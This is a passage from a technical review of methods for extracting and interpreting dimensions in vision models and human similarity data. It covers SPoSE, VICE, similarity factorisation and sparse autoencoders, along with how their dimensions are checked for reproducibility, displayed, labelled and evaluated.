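Here {i_s, j_s, k_s} is a triplet, {y_s, z_s} is the chosen pair, and p is the softmax rule that turns dot products into choice probabilities. The first sum penalises poor predictions. In the example of the dog, the robin and the fire engine, the dog and robin had a probability of 0.58, so choosing that pair would add 0.54 to the loss. Choosing the dog and the fire engine, which had a probability of 0.10, would add 2.30. The second sum, an L1 penalty, adds up all the weights and pushes them towards zero unless they improve the predictions.

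The penalty also limits the number of dimensions. Suppose two columns both stand for redness, and an apple and a cherry each have weight 1 on both. The columns add 1 + 1 = 2 to the dot product of the two objects. A single column with weights of √2 would also add 2, but the penalty for each object would be about 1.41λ instead of 2λ. Training therefore tends to merge redundant columns and leave the spare ones close to zero. A penalty on squared weights would not have this effect, because each object's squared weights sum to 2 in both cases.

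Zheng and colleagues fitted their model to 1.45 million judgements, starting with 90 dimensions. They chose λ = 0.008 because it gave the best predictions for a tenth of the judgements, which they had held out of training. They discarded dimensions with average weights below 0.02, which left 49, and the median object had non-zero weights on 14 of these. The 49 dimensions predicted 63.7% of new choices, against a noise ceiling of 67.3%. Hebart and colleagues published a fuller account in 2020. By then there were 1.46 million judgements, from around 5,000 people according to the commentary *How the mind sees the world*. Some dimensions are categories such as food, while others concern use, material or visual pattern.

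SPoSE produced 66 dimensions from the 4.70 million judgements that Hebart and colleagues released in 2023. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* (Contier, Baker and Hebart, 2024) lists labels for several of them, such as "animal-related", "thin/flat/wrapping" and "repetitive/spiky". The judgements used only one photograph of each object, so the dimensions do not capture how photographs of the same object differ. To score 8,740 images for a brain-imaging study, Contier and colleagues fine-tuned the image-text model CLIP to predict the dimension weights from each image.

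### VICE

An L1 penalty on non-negative weights amounts to assuming in advance that they follow an exponential distribution, in which larger values become steadily rarer. *VICE* points out that the weights on SPoSE's two most important dimensions look different, with a spike at zero and a wide spread of other values. The method it introduces, Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings, starts from a "spike-and-slab" assumption, or prior:

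$$p(X_{if})=\pi\,\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_{\text{spike}}^2)+(1-\pi)\,\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_{\text{slab}}^2)$$

Each 𝒩 is a bell curve centred on zero. The spike is narrow and the slab is wide, with default standard deviations of 0.25 and 1.0. By default π is 0.5, so a weight is equally likely to come from either.

VICE also estimates how certain each weight is, by learning a mean and a standard deviation for it. At every training step, it draws a value for each weight from the corresponding normal distribution, sets negative values to zero, and computes the choice probabilities. The loss combines the prediction error with a term that grows as the learned distributions depart from the prior. VICE divides this term by the number of judgements, so the prior matters less with more data. Trained on the full set of about 1.5 million judgements, VICE predicted 63.8% of choices correctly and SPoSE 63.7%.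 With 5% of the data, SPoSE did only slightly better than guessing, while VICE still did much better.

VICE uses its uncertainty estimates to decide which dimensions to prune. For each dimension, it counts the objects whose weight is above zero with at least 95% probability, correcting for the number of objects it tests. It drops any dimension with five or fewer such objects. Training stops when the number of remaining dimensions has not changed for 500 passes through the data. Over 20 runs, VICE kept 44 dimensions on average and SPoSE kept 52. About 87% of VICE's dimensions and 81% of SPoSE's had an average correlation above 0.8 with their best matches in the other runs.

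### Getting choices from a model

SPoSE and VICE need only a list of choices, so a model can replace the participants. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* did this with VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet labels. It used 24,102 photographs, 13 for each THINGS object.

In an invented example, the penultimate layer gives (2, −0.3, 1) for an apple, (1.5, 0.5, −0.2) for a cherry and (−1, 2, 1) for a van. Setting negative numbers to zero leaves (2, 0, 1), (1.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 2, 1). The dot product is 3 for the apple and cherry, but only 1 for either fruit and the van, so the van is the odd one out. The study fitted VICE to the 20 million choices it simulated this way, starting from 150 dimensions. VICE kept 70 dimensions for VGG-16, and these captured 84% of the variance in similarity between images. It kept 68 when fitted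 to the 4.7 million human judgements.

A choice records which pair was most similar but not by how much, so recovering degrees of similarity takes many triplets. *VICE* includes a formula for a sufficient number. Suppose there are m objects and d dimensions, with each weight rounded to one of five values. The error rate on new triplets will then, with 99.9% probability, be less than 10 percentage points above the rate on the training triplets if

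$$n\geq 50\,(md\ln 5+\ln 1000)$$

The formula gives 7.3 million triplets for 1,854 objects and 49 dimensions. This estimate is conservative, since SPoSE predicted people's choices well with a fifth as many. But collecting choices from a model takes only computing time, so there is little reason to limit their number.

Setting negative numbers to zero has no effect on a layer that ends in a ReLU, but in other layers it makes the odd-one-out choices depend on the model's axes. In the earlier example with four images, a 45-degree rotation moved the dog to (0.71, 0.71), and the car and bus to (−0.71, 0.71). The dot product of the car and bus is still 1, and the dog's dot product with each is still 0. After negative numbers are set to zero, all three dot products are 0.5 and there is no odd one out. For a transformer such as DINO, whose outputs can be negative, a researcher can avoid this by using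 the dot products of the original numbers.

### Factorising a similarity matrix

Symmetric non-negative factorisation works directly from the similarities, without simulating any choices. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, developed it into a general method called SRF. For non-negative representations, SRF uses dot products as similarities. For representations that include negative numbers, it uses a radial basis function kernel:

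$$S_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\|x_i-x_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The numerator is the squared distance between the representations of images i and j, and σ is 0.4 times the median distance. The similarity is 1 for identical representations, 0.46 at half the median distance, and 0.04 at the median distance. Half of all pairs therefore have similarities of 0.04 or less, so the dimensions mostly describe which images are close neighbours.

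SRF then looks for a table W, with a row for each image and a column for each dimension, that solves

$$\min_{W\geq 0}\|S-WW^\top\|^2$$

The error is the sum of squared differences between the actual similarities and the predicted ones, which are the dot products of the images' weights. Suppose an orange has weight 0.7 on both "round" and "food", a ball has 0.9 on "round" only, and a loaf has 0.9 on "food" only. The predicted similarity is 0.63 between the orange and each of the other two, and 0 between the ball and the loaf. A method that sorted images into separate groups would have to put the orange with either the ball or the loaf.

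The result does not depend on the model's axes, because rotating them leaves the dot products, and therefore the distances, unchanged. Adding the same list to every representation also leaves the distances unchanged. Multiplying every representation by a constant changes σ by the same factor, so S stays the same. Stretching a single coordinate does change S, so the result depends on whether the researcher rescales the coordinates first. Mahner and colleagues use the same factorisation in their comparison of 162 vision models.

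As in non-negative contrastive learning, requiring the weights to be non-negative makes the columns of W unique except for their order, provided that every dimension has at least one image with a nonzero score on that dimension only.

### How many dimensions?

SRF requires the number of dimensions in advance. Mahner, Lam and colleagues choose this number by hiding some similarities, fitting W to the rest and measuring how well WWᵀ predicts the hidden ones. Too few dimensions can merge distinct properties, and too many can fit noise. They warn that surplus dimensions may look coherent even though they reflect nothing stable in the data.

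Hiding entries of a similarity matrix is a weak test for choosing the number of dimensions, because the visible entries can determine the hidden ones. With a single dimension, the similarity of two images is the product of their weights. If image A has weight 1 and its similarities to B and C are 0.8 and 0.5, those are also the weights of B and C, so the similarity of B and C has to be 0.4. The same problem arises with more dimensions once enough similarities are visible, and it favours choosing too many dimensions.

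SRF reduces the problem by discarding some of the matrix before the test, keeping enough to preserve 90% of its main structure. It then predicts each fifth of the remaining pairs from the other four fifths. For CLIP, each fit still used about 71% of the 1.7 million pairs, or 16 similarities for every weight, so some of the bias may remain. Simulations with a known number of dimensions provide better evidence for the procedure. In these, SRF came closer to the true number than two standard methods, the scree test and parallel analysis.

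Across eight datasets, the chosen number of dimensions ranged from 2, for human judgements of 92 images, to 268, for associations between 8,647 words. The dimensions accounted for a median of 88% of the variance in similarity (R² = 0.88), excluding the word associations, which needed a different measure. Reliability across random starts exceeded 0.82 in every dataset. Only one dataset came from an artificial network, the image-text model CLIP. That dataset yielded 40 dimensions for 1,854 images, with an R² of 0.88 and a reliability of 0.94.

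The human odd-one-out data show how much the number of dimensions depends on the method and the amount of data. Mahner and colleagues applied SRF to these data by setting the similarity of two objects to roughly the proportion of triplets containing both in which people picked the third object as the odd one out.

| Method | Human judgements | Dimensions | Correct on new triplets |
|---|---|---|---|
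| SPoSE | about 1.5 million | 49 | 63.7% |
| VICE | about 1.5 million | 44 on average | 63.8% |
| SPoSE | 4.7 million | 66 | 64.1% |
| SRF | 4.7 million | 35 | 64.0% |

SRF predicted choices almost as well as SPoSE with 35 dimensions instead of 66. Neither number is therefore a count of the properties that people use, and the same caution applies to the number of dimensions extracted from a model.

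### Sparse autoencoders

A few dozen dimensions may leave out much of what a model represents. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has coordinates by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe how a sparse autoencoder tries to separate these features. From an activation e, it computes

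$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(e-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat e=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder produces z, a list of feature values that is usually much longer than e. The decoder rebuilds e by multiplying each feature's direction, a column of W_dec, by the feature's value and adding the results. The two b terms are offsets, and σ here is a function that makes z sparse.

In the simplest version, used in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), σ is a ReLU and training minimises ‖e − ê‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The L1 penalty turns most features off, but it also shrinks the values of those that stay on. A TopK autoencoder keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. With K = 2, the values (2.1, 0.3, 1.4, 0.9) become (2.1, 0, 1.4, 0). The researcher sets the number of active features directly by choosing K, so the loss can consist mainly of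 the reconstruction error.

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) trained autoencoders on activations from several vision models, including the self-supervised DINOv2. The study divided each ImageNet photograph into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, and DINOv2 produced an activation of 768 numbers for each patch. The 1.28 million photographs gave about 250 million activations, and training went through them 50 times. By default, each autoencoder's dictionary had five features for every number in an activation, or 3,840 for DINOv2.

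Features learned from patches can be local. In a dictionary of 16,000 features for DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found one for the shadows of dogs, one for the edges of petals and one for barbers but not their clients. Chiaburu and colleagues score a whole image on such a feature by taking its highest value over all patches.

Some features may be dead, meaning they never activate. Dead features have no top-weighted images, so researchers should count them before treating dictionary size as the number of dimensions found. Fel and colleagues found no dead features in a TopK dictionary of 2,000 features for DINOv2.

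Good reconstruction does not guarantee that people can understand the features. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that features in vision encoders are interpretable, judged by its own metrics. But Chiaburu and colleagues found that common metrics, including reconstruction quality and sparsity, did not correlate with one another or with an interpretability score they had checked in a user study. They tested DINOv2, the image-text model SigLIP and a standard vision transformer (ViT).

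*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) questions whether a concept in DINO is a direction at all. It proposes that the model represents an image patch as a mixture of landmarks, such as a rabbit among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures. A concept would then be a region of the representation space, and a score along one direction would only approximate it. The proposal rests partly on the fact that each attention head outputs a weighted average of its inputs' value vectors.

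### Instability between runs

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn quite different features. Fel and colleagues measured this by changing only the random seed, pairing the features of the two dictionaries as closely as possible, and averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs. The table gives their results for DINOv2 with 2,000 features. Convex NMF is an older factorisation method, and RA-SAE is their own.

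| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU autoencoder with L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| TopK autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| RA-SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

As a first approximation, Fel and colleagues interpret a stability of about 0.5 to mean that half the features return and half are new. But an average of 0.54 could also mean that every feature had turned by about 57 degrees. Only the values for individual features can distinguish these cases, and they matter more than the average to someone interpreting a particular feature.

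RA-SAE, a relaxed archetypal autoencoder, improves stability by tying features to the data. Each feature in an archetypal autoencoder is a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to one, whereas an ordinary autoencoder's features can point in any direction, even one with no activations. Averaging over 250 million activations is impractical, so Fel and colleagues first reduce them to 32,000 cluster centres. The relaxed version lets each feature differ slightly from its weighted average.

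RA-SAE also did better on images with known contents. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, trained autoencoders on DINOv2's representations of them, and checked whether a single feature could detect each kind of object. The best features were right 94% of the time with RA-SAE and 81% with TopK. However, RA-SAE's features are more alike. The stable rank of its dictionary, a rough count of the directions that dominate it, was 5.9, against 141.6 for TopK. Similar features are easier to match across runs, which may explain part of the gain in stability.

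*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) uses cosine similarity to compare TopK dictionaries from DINOv2 and DINOv3. Its premise is that DINOv3 refines DINOv2's features, so the dictionaries should match closely. But the comparison makes sense only if the two models share axes, and separately trained networks may not. Low similarity could therefore result from different axes even if the features are the same.

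### What each method keeps and loses

| | Odd-one-out choices | Similarity factorisation | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | most similar pair in each triplet | similarity of each pair of images | activations, often for single patches |
| Typical output | a few dozen whole-image dimensions | a few dozen whole-image dimensions | thousands of features, often local |
| Can also use human judgements | yes | yes | no |
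| Scores new images directly | no | no | yes |
| Main weakness | needs many triplets to recover degrees of similarity | favours properties that affect many pairs | can change greatly between runs |

The methods differ most clearly in how they handle rare properties. If only three of 1,854 images show a zip, the zip can raise the similarity of only three pairs out of 1.7 million, so a factorisation with 40 dimensions will probably omit it. VICE would remove a zip dimension because it requires at least five objects per dimension. A sparse autoencoder can give the zip its own feature if the training images contain enough zips.

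The inability to score new images is easier to fix. In the VGG-16 study, a linear regression from the penultimate layer to the 70 dimensions explained more than 75% of the variance in each. The regression can then estimate any image's weights on these dimensions.

The results of all three methods depend on the choice of images. *Core dimensions of human material perception* used triplet similarity judgements, as in THINGS, but with 600 photographs of 200 materials. More than 1.8 million judgements gave 36 dimensions, many of which describe surface reflectance and texture. Photographs of whole objects would have made many of these differences less important. A model's dimensions likewise depend on the images a researcher shows it, and a property that hardly varies among them will not appear.

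Factorisation is the simplest choice for comparing a self-supervised model with people, because it produces the same kind of output for both and does not depend on the model's axes. A sparse autoencoder is better for finding rare or local features within one model.

### Checking reproducibility before interpretation

SPoSE, VICE, SRF and sparse autoencoders can all reach different solutions from different random starts. Before looking at any top-weighted images, a researcher should therefore find out which dimensions come back. The VGG-16 study did this with 32 runs of VICE, and SRF uses a similar check with 30 runs. The steps are:

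1. Repeat the extraction with different random seeds and the same data and settings.
2. Split the images into two halves. Using one half, find the dimension in another run that correlates most strongly with the dimension of interest.
3. Compute the correlation of these two dimensions on the other half.
4. Repeat this for the other runs and average the correlations for each dimension.

The split matters because picking the best of many candidates inflates its correlation. If the weights were roughly normally distributed, the best match among 70 unrelated dimensions would correlate at about 0.35 by chance across 46 images, and at about 0.08 across 927.

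Some dimensions can be unreproducible even when the average reproducibility is high, so each dimension needs its own score. *VICE* counts a dimension as reproducible if its average correlation is above 0.8, a reasonable threshold for deciding which dimensions to interpret. The VGG-16 study uses the run with the highest average reproducibility, while SRF uses the run most similar to the others. Mahner, Lam and colleagues advise against averaging the runs, because the average may not itself be a solution and can distort the similarities.

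The same check works for a sparse autoencoder, using its features' values on a set of images. It is worth repeating after removing some of the training data, because Fel and colleagues saw similar instability when they changed only 5% or 10% of the data.

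## Showing a dimension through its top-weighted images and naming it

Once a dimension has proved reproducible, a researcher can try to find out what it stands for. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a set of images and put some of them aside.
2. Compute the weight of each remaining image on the dimension.
3. Sort the images by weight.
4. Display some of them.
5. Write a label for what they share.
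6. Check whether the label predicts the weights of the images put aside.

Sorting is mechanical, but the other steps involve choices that can change the label.

### Choosing and scoring the images

Shared properties are easy to spot in photographs that show a single object and little else, like those in THINGS. But these photographs offer few clear examples of clutter or layout, so Mahner and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with ObjectNet, which shows objects in cluttered real-world scenes from varied viewpoints. They ranked their 162 models by how consistently each model's dimensions reappeared in the others, and the two image sets gave similar rankings (a correlation of 0.81). This result compares whole models, so someone could still label a particular dimension differently depending on which image set they used.

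The model's training set contains the images that shaped the dimension, and it is usually large enough to include strong examples of rare properties. It can also be imbalanced. ImageNet contains so many breeds of dog that the top-weighted images for a fur dimension might all be dogs. Labelling the dimension with one image set and checking the label with another reduces the risk of mislabelling.

The image set can also make a theme look more important than it is. In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, 56 of the 200 materials formed a cluster of metals and stones. Almost all of the 600 photographs had some weight on the dimension labelled "mineral", probably because the set contained so many minerals. When the researchers removed 36 metals and stones, the dimensions became only slightly less reproducible, and removing 36 random materials had a similar effect. The "mineral" dimension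 became less prominent but did not disappear. A set can also hide themes. The study left out food, so no food dimension could appear in people's judgements.

Coordinates and sparse-autoencoder features give each image's weight directly, while a dimension from factorisation needs a regression to predict the weight of any new image, as in the VGG-16 study. If a feature has a value for each patch, those values have to be combined into one weight per image. Taking the highest value, as Chiaburu and colleagues did, favours small details, while taking the average favours textures that fill the picture.

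### How many images, and from where in the ranking

Displays vary considerably in size. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) used one of the smallest in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, their study of sparse-autoencoder features from six vision transformers.

| Study | Source of the dimensions | Display |
|---|---|---|
| Colin and colleagues | supervised, self-supervised and image-text transformers | nine top-weighted images, with heat maps and one synthetic image |
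| *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* | VGG-16, a supervised network | 30 images in five rows: the top of the ranking, then 8%, 16%, 24% and 32% of the way down |
| Mahner and colleagues | 162 models of several kinds | 64 top-weighted images, at most one per object |
| *Core dimensions of human material perception* | human judgements | images ranging from high to low weights |

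Showing fewer top images leaves room for larger pictures and heat maps, but makes it more likely that the images share something by coincidence. If half the images in a set show plants, a feature that has nothing to do with plants will still have plants in all of its top five images one time in 32, and in all of its top nine one time in 512. Most of the dictionaries in Colin and colleagues' study had 7,680 features. In a dictionary of that size, about 240 unrelated features would look like plant features if five images were shown for each, and about 15 if nine were shown. A row of random images from the same set helps to expose such coincidences.

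The limit of one image per object prevents a few objects from filling the grid. With 12 photographs of each object, six kinds of object could fill all 64 places. But the limit also hides useful information. The grid for a zip dimension would show one zip and 63 other things. If a dimension gave high weights only to red cups, its grid would show a single cup, and the viewer could not tell that white cups score low. A second grid without the limit therefore helps.

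The lower rows show whether a theme continues beyond the most extreme images. In this invented example, each row shows images with similar weights.

| Row | Typical weight | Images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | strawberries, cherries, raspberries, a red apple |
| 2 | 0.7 | a red car, a red cup, redcurrants |
| 3 | 0.5 | a red sock, a brick wall |
| 4 | 0.2 | a pink purse, an orange traffic cone |
| 5 | 0 | a banana, a lime, a blue car, a white cup |

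The label for this dimension is "red". The top row alone would suggest "fruit", but the second row includes a red car and a red cup, and the banana and lime at the bottom have zero weight. If the banana and lime had weights of 0.3, "red, and to a lesser extent fruit" would be more accurate.

Spacing rows by rank works less well for narrow dimensions. In the VGG-16 study, the images in the second row ranked about 1,900 places down. If only 200 of the photographs showed dogs, a dog dimension would have no dogs below the top row. Spacing rows by weight, as in the example, avoids this problem.

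### Heat maps, crops and synthetic images

A heat map shows which parts of an image most affect its weight on a dimension. The VGG-16 study used Grad-CAM, which works backwards through the network to estimate how small changes at each position would change the weight. Colin and colleagues used RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the feature responds. They also made maps with a second method, HSIC, and the peaks of those maps usually fell in areas that RISE also marked strongly. Median scores for this agreement were between 0.89 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

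Heat maps are most useful when an image contains several things. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes an automatic method for naming features of an image-text model. In early results, adding heat maps typically raised the method's F1 score by about 0.2. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a description fits most of the images that activate the feature and few of the others. But a heat map only shows where a feature responds, so several explanations can remain. If it highlights a strawberry, the feature could be responding to fruit, redness or seeds.

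Cropping each picture around the peak of its heat map removes distractions. Colin and colleagues found that descriptions more specific than the name of the main object, such as "stingray's bulging eyes", generally scored better against crops than against whole images. Crops suit local features like this one, but if a dimension describes a whole scene, a crop could remove the parts of the image needed to name it.

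Synthetic images are not limited to what the image set happens to contain. The VGG-16 study made them with StyleGAN-XL, a network that generates a picture from a list of numbers called a code. It generated 100,000 random pictures, kept those with the highest predicted weights on the dimension, and adjusted their codes to minimise

$$L=-\alpha\,\hat y_j-\beta\log p_j$$

Here ŷ_j is the predicted weight on dimension j, and p_j is a probability that rises as dimension j stands out from the others. The constants α and β set the balance between a high weight and one specific to dimension j. The resulting images seemed to match the labels people had given the dimensions.

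Synthetic images may be misleading. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that someone with access to a network can change its synthetic images almost arbitrarily while barely affecting how it handles photographs. They also found that, even in ordinary networks, synthetic images mostly take different paths through the network than photographs do. If a synthetic image showed what a cat unit responds to in photographs of cats, both should activate similar units along the way. They also proved that such images can guarantee a correct understanding only if one already knows a lot about the network. StyleGAN-XL's images look more like photographs, which may reduce the problem, but they can show only what the generator has learned to produce.

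Real photographs should be shown before synthetic images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, 2020) reports on a test in which people predicted which of two images would strongly activate part of a convolutional network. They were right 92% of the time after seeing natural examples and 82% after seeing synthetic ones.

Editing a photograph can provide more direct evidence. The VGG-16 study changed the colour, shape or background of images and measured the effect on the predicted weights, which mostly changed as expected. In the invented example, turning a strawberry green would help show whether the dimension represents "red" or "fruit". The study's methods can still miss part of what a dimension represents. The heat maps and synthetic images seemed to support the labels, but the animal dimension also gave high weights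 to cages.

### Labels written by people

*Core dimensions of human material perception* asked 20 native English speakers to describe each dimension in their own words. Participants saw images ranging from high to low weights on the dimension and gave about two labels each. The three most common labels for a dimension made up 81% of the answers on average, but only 15% for one dimension. Some labels named a category ("mineral"), while others described texture ("grainy") or physical behaviour ("viscous"). The researchers warn against treating the most common labels as a perfect summary, because words are unlikely to capture every nuance. It therefore helps to check a dimension's weights as well as its name before reusing it.

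For VGG-16, 12 people gave up to five labels per dimension, and the researchers showed the six most common labels in a word cloud. Agreement among the labelers is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that a label is right, because twenty people who see only the top row of the invented example might all write "fruit".

Colin and colleagues asked participants to describe each feature in a short text and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. They measured plausibility, or how well a description fit the images, by using CLIP to compare it with crops from the feature's nine top-weighted images. Mismatched descriptions and crops scored about 0.19 on average. They measured agreement separately, using a language model to compare different people's descriptions of the same feature.

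| Model | Training | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labels | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labels | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | self-supervised | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | self-supervised | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | captions | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | captions | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but their descriptions agreed least and had the second-lowest plausibility. So a researcher who feels sure of what a DINOv2 feature means should still test the label. The plausibility score is also limited because it relies on CLIP and covers only the top nine images. A label like "fruit" could score well but not fit images further down the ranking.

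### Checking the label on unseen images

A good label should predict which unseen images have high weights and which have low ones. In the invented example, the researcher marks each of eight unseen images 1 if a label applies and 0 if it does not.

| Image | Weight | "Fruit" | "Red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| raspberry | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| red car | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| red cup | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| red sock | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
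| banana | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| lime | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| blue car | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| white cup | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights have a correlation of 0.96 with "red" and −0.02 with "fruit". A test on the raspberry alone could not have distinguished between the two labels.

The choice of low-scoring images also matters. The method in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* generates a description from up to five top samples, then tests it on other high-scoring samples and on random ones. Random images seldom include red cars or green fruit, so "fruit" might pass this test if most of the high-scoring images were fruit. Images that fit only one of the competing labels make a better test.

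Setting units to zero, as Prince and colleagues did, cannot replace this check. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) points out that this method shows how much the model depends on a neuron, but not whether the neuron's description is correct.

### Automatic naming

Labeling thousands of sparse-autoencoder features by hand takes a great deal of time, so researchers have tried to automate it. An early method, Network Dissection, compared the image regions where a neuron was active with regions that people had marked as particular objects, parts or textures, and could therefore find only those concepts.

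CLIP-Dissect needs no annotated images. It starts from a long list of candidate words and uses CLIP to score how well each word fits each image. It then names the neuron with the word whose scores across the images best match the neuron's activations. The method needs only the activations of the model being studied, so it also works for a self-supervised model, which has no text of its own. But the names depend on what CLIP has learned from captions, so a property that captions rarely mention, such as a slight blur, may be hard to name.

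Captioning methods write a description instead of choosing a word. MILAN trains a network to describe the images that most activate a neuron, while Describe-and-Dissect uses existing language models for this. MAIA gives a language model tools to run experiments. The model can look at a neuron's top images, propose an explanation, generate or edit images to test it, and revise the explanation. In the invented example, MAIA could itself recolour the strawberry. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies a similar approach to neurons in the monkey visual system, using computer models of the neurons to test proposed descriptions.

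### The accuracy of automatic names

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods for naming neurons, using 100 random neurons from each of two supervised networks. Online workers saw a name with 15 images at a time and selected the images it fitted. The researchers then correlated these answers with the neuron's activations, much as in the example above.

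Rare concepts make this difficult. The workers gave wrong answers about 13% of the time. If a concept appeared in 10 of 10,000 images, one worker checking them all would find about nine of the ten and wrongly select about 1,300 others. A small random sample would probably contain no true example. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore chose mostly images that strongly activated the neuron and seemed to fit the name according to the image-text model SigLIP. They corrected for this selection and combined the workers' answers in a way that allowed for mistakes. Their methods reduced the cost of the study from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

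| Method | How it chooses a name | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | fits words to the whole range of activations | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | matches words to activations with CLIP | 0.150 | 0.123 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | describes the top images with language models | 0.158 | 0.067 |
| INVERT | finds the class label that best separates high from low activations | 0.126 | 0.077 |
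| MAIA | runs experiments with a language-model agent | 0.122 | 0.094 |

Linear Explanations came first for both networks, but its lead over the next-best method was only slightly larger than the standard errors. SigLIP, which it used to choose names, also helped select the test images. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute its success to fitting the whole range of activations. The language-model methods focused on the top images and often produced names that were too specific.

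These correlations are all low. Even 0.178 means a name accounts for only about 3% of the variance in activation. This is partly because workers make mistakes and a yes-or-no label cannot predict how strongly a neuron responds, but a short name still leaves out most of what these neurons do. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that language-model methods might do better on sparse-autoencoder features, which tend to have a single meaning. They also used GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, both much weaker than current models.

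A correct description can also score low because of how it is tested. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) used descriptions to predict the activations of neurons in InternVL 2.5, an image-text model. For visual neurons, descriptions written from top samples scored 0.148, and descriptions written from random samples scored 0.132. But all the test samples came from each neuron's top 20. If these all showed dogs, "dog" would be a correct description but could not predict which sample activated the neuron most. The small gap is therefore weak evidence about whether the descriptions were right.

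Mahner and colleagues had three newer language models (Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna) each describe 1,059 dimensions from the same 64-image grids that human raters saw. Two language models then scored the descriptions for semantic and visual content, and the researchers used the scores to classify each dimension as semantic, visual, both or neither. These classifications matched the majority of human raters for 52% of dimensions, while individual raters matched the majority 65% of the time on average. The scores' correlation with human ratings was 0.76 for semantic content and 0.54 for visual content, so automatic descriptions of visual dimensions need more checking.

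The language models could also recognise when a grid had no theme, though not always. For one grid, all ten human raters found no shared property. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash agreed, but GPT-5.6 Luna noted that many images showed a single colourful subject.

These evaluations don't report accuracy separately for self-supervised models. Oikarinen and colleagues tested supervised networks, and the 52% from Mahner and colleagues combines several kinds of model. People found DINOv2's features harder to describe than those of a supervised network, so automatic names for such features need at least as much checking.

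### Dimensions with several themes

Some dimensions have no single correct name. A neuron might respond to both cats and the fronts of cars, and if the cats score higher, a display of the top nine images may show no cars. Linear Explanations can describe such a neuron as a weighted sum, for example 3 × "cat" + 2 × "car". In an automatic test by Oikarinen and colleagues, a version of the method that used class labels had a correlation of 0.18 for ResNet-50 with one label per neuron, and 0.29 with an average of 4.4 labels. For ViT-B/16, the correlation rose from 0.27 with one label to 0.32 with an average of two. Extra labels make a good fit easier to achieve, but the large gain for ResNet-50 suggests many of its neurons respond to more than one thing.

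A researcher can look for separate themes in a dimension by grouping its high-weighted images by similarity and labelling each group. Asking raters directly also helps. In the VGG-16 study, two experts judged whether each dimension reflected one concept, several concepts or nothing interpretable, and agreed 90% of the time. If the groups have nothing in common, listing their themes is better than inventing a broad label such as "objects" that would fit almost any image.

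## Measuring whether people understand a dimension from its images

Someone who understands a dimension should be able to predict which new images score high on it. Researchers can test this without asking people to label the dimension, by showing them some of its top-scoring images and asking which of two new images belongs with them. People often answer correctly more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy depends heavily on which images they choose between.

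### Groups found by self-supervised models

*Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020) reports an early test of this kind on two self-supervised models, SeLa and MoCo. SeLa sorts images into clusters as it trains. MoCo, a contrastive model, produces only representations, so the researchers grouped these into 3,000 clusters to match SeLa. Participants saw ten random images from a cluster and picked which of two new images also belonged to it. Guessing would be right half the time.

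Laina and colleagues also measured each cluster's purity, or how closely it matched a single ImageNet category:

$$\text{purity} = 1-\frac{H}{\log 1000}$$

H is the entropy of the category labels in the cluster, which is zero if every image has the same label. A cluster spread evenly over 16 of the 1,000 categories has a purity of 0.60, and one spread evenly over 32 has a purity of 0.50. For clusters with purities between 0.5 and 0.6, participants were still right 97.2% of the time for SeLa and 96.5% for MoCo. People can therefore recognise groups that don't match any ImageNet category.

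Laina and colleagues obtained these scores by drawing the wrong answer at random from the other clusters. When they drew it from the most similar cluster instead, accuracy fell to between 55% and 75% at every level of purity. For MoCo clusters with purities between 0.7 and 0.8, it fell from 100% to 63.5%. They suggest that 3,000 clusters probably divide the images too finely, which would make some similar clusters hard to tell apart.

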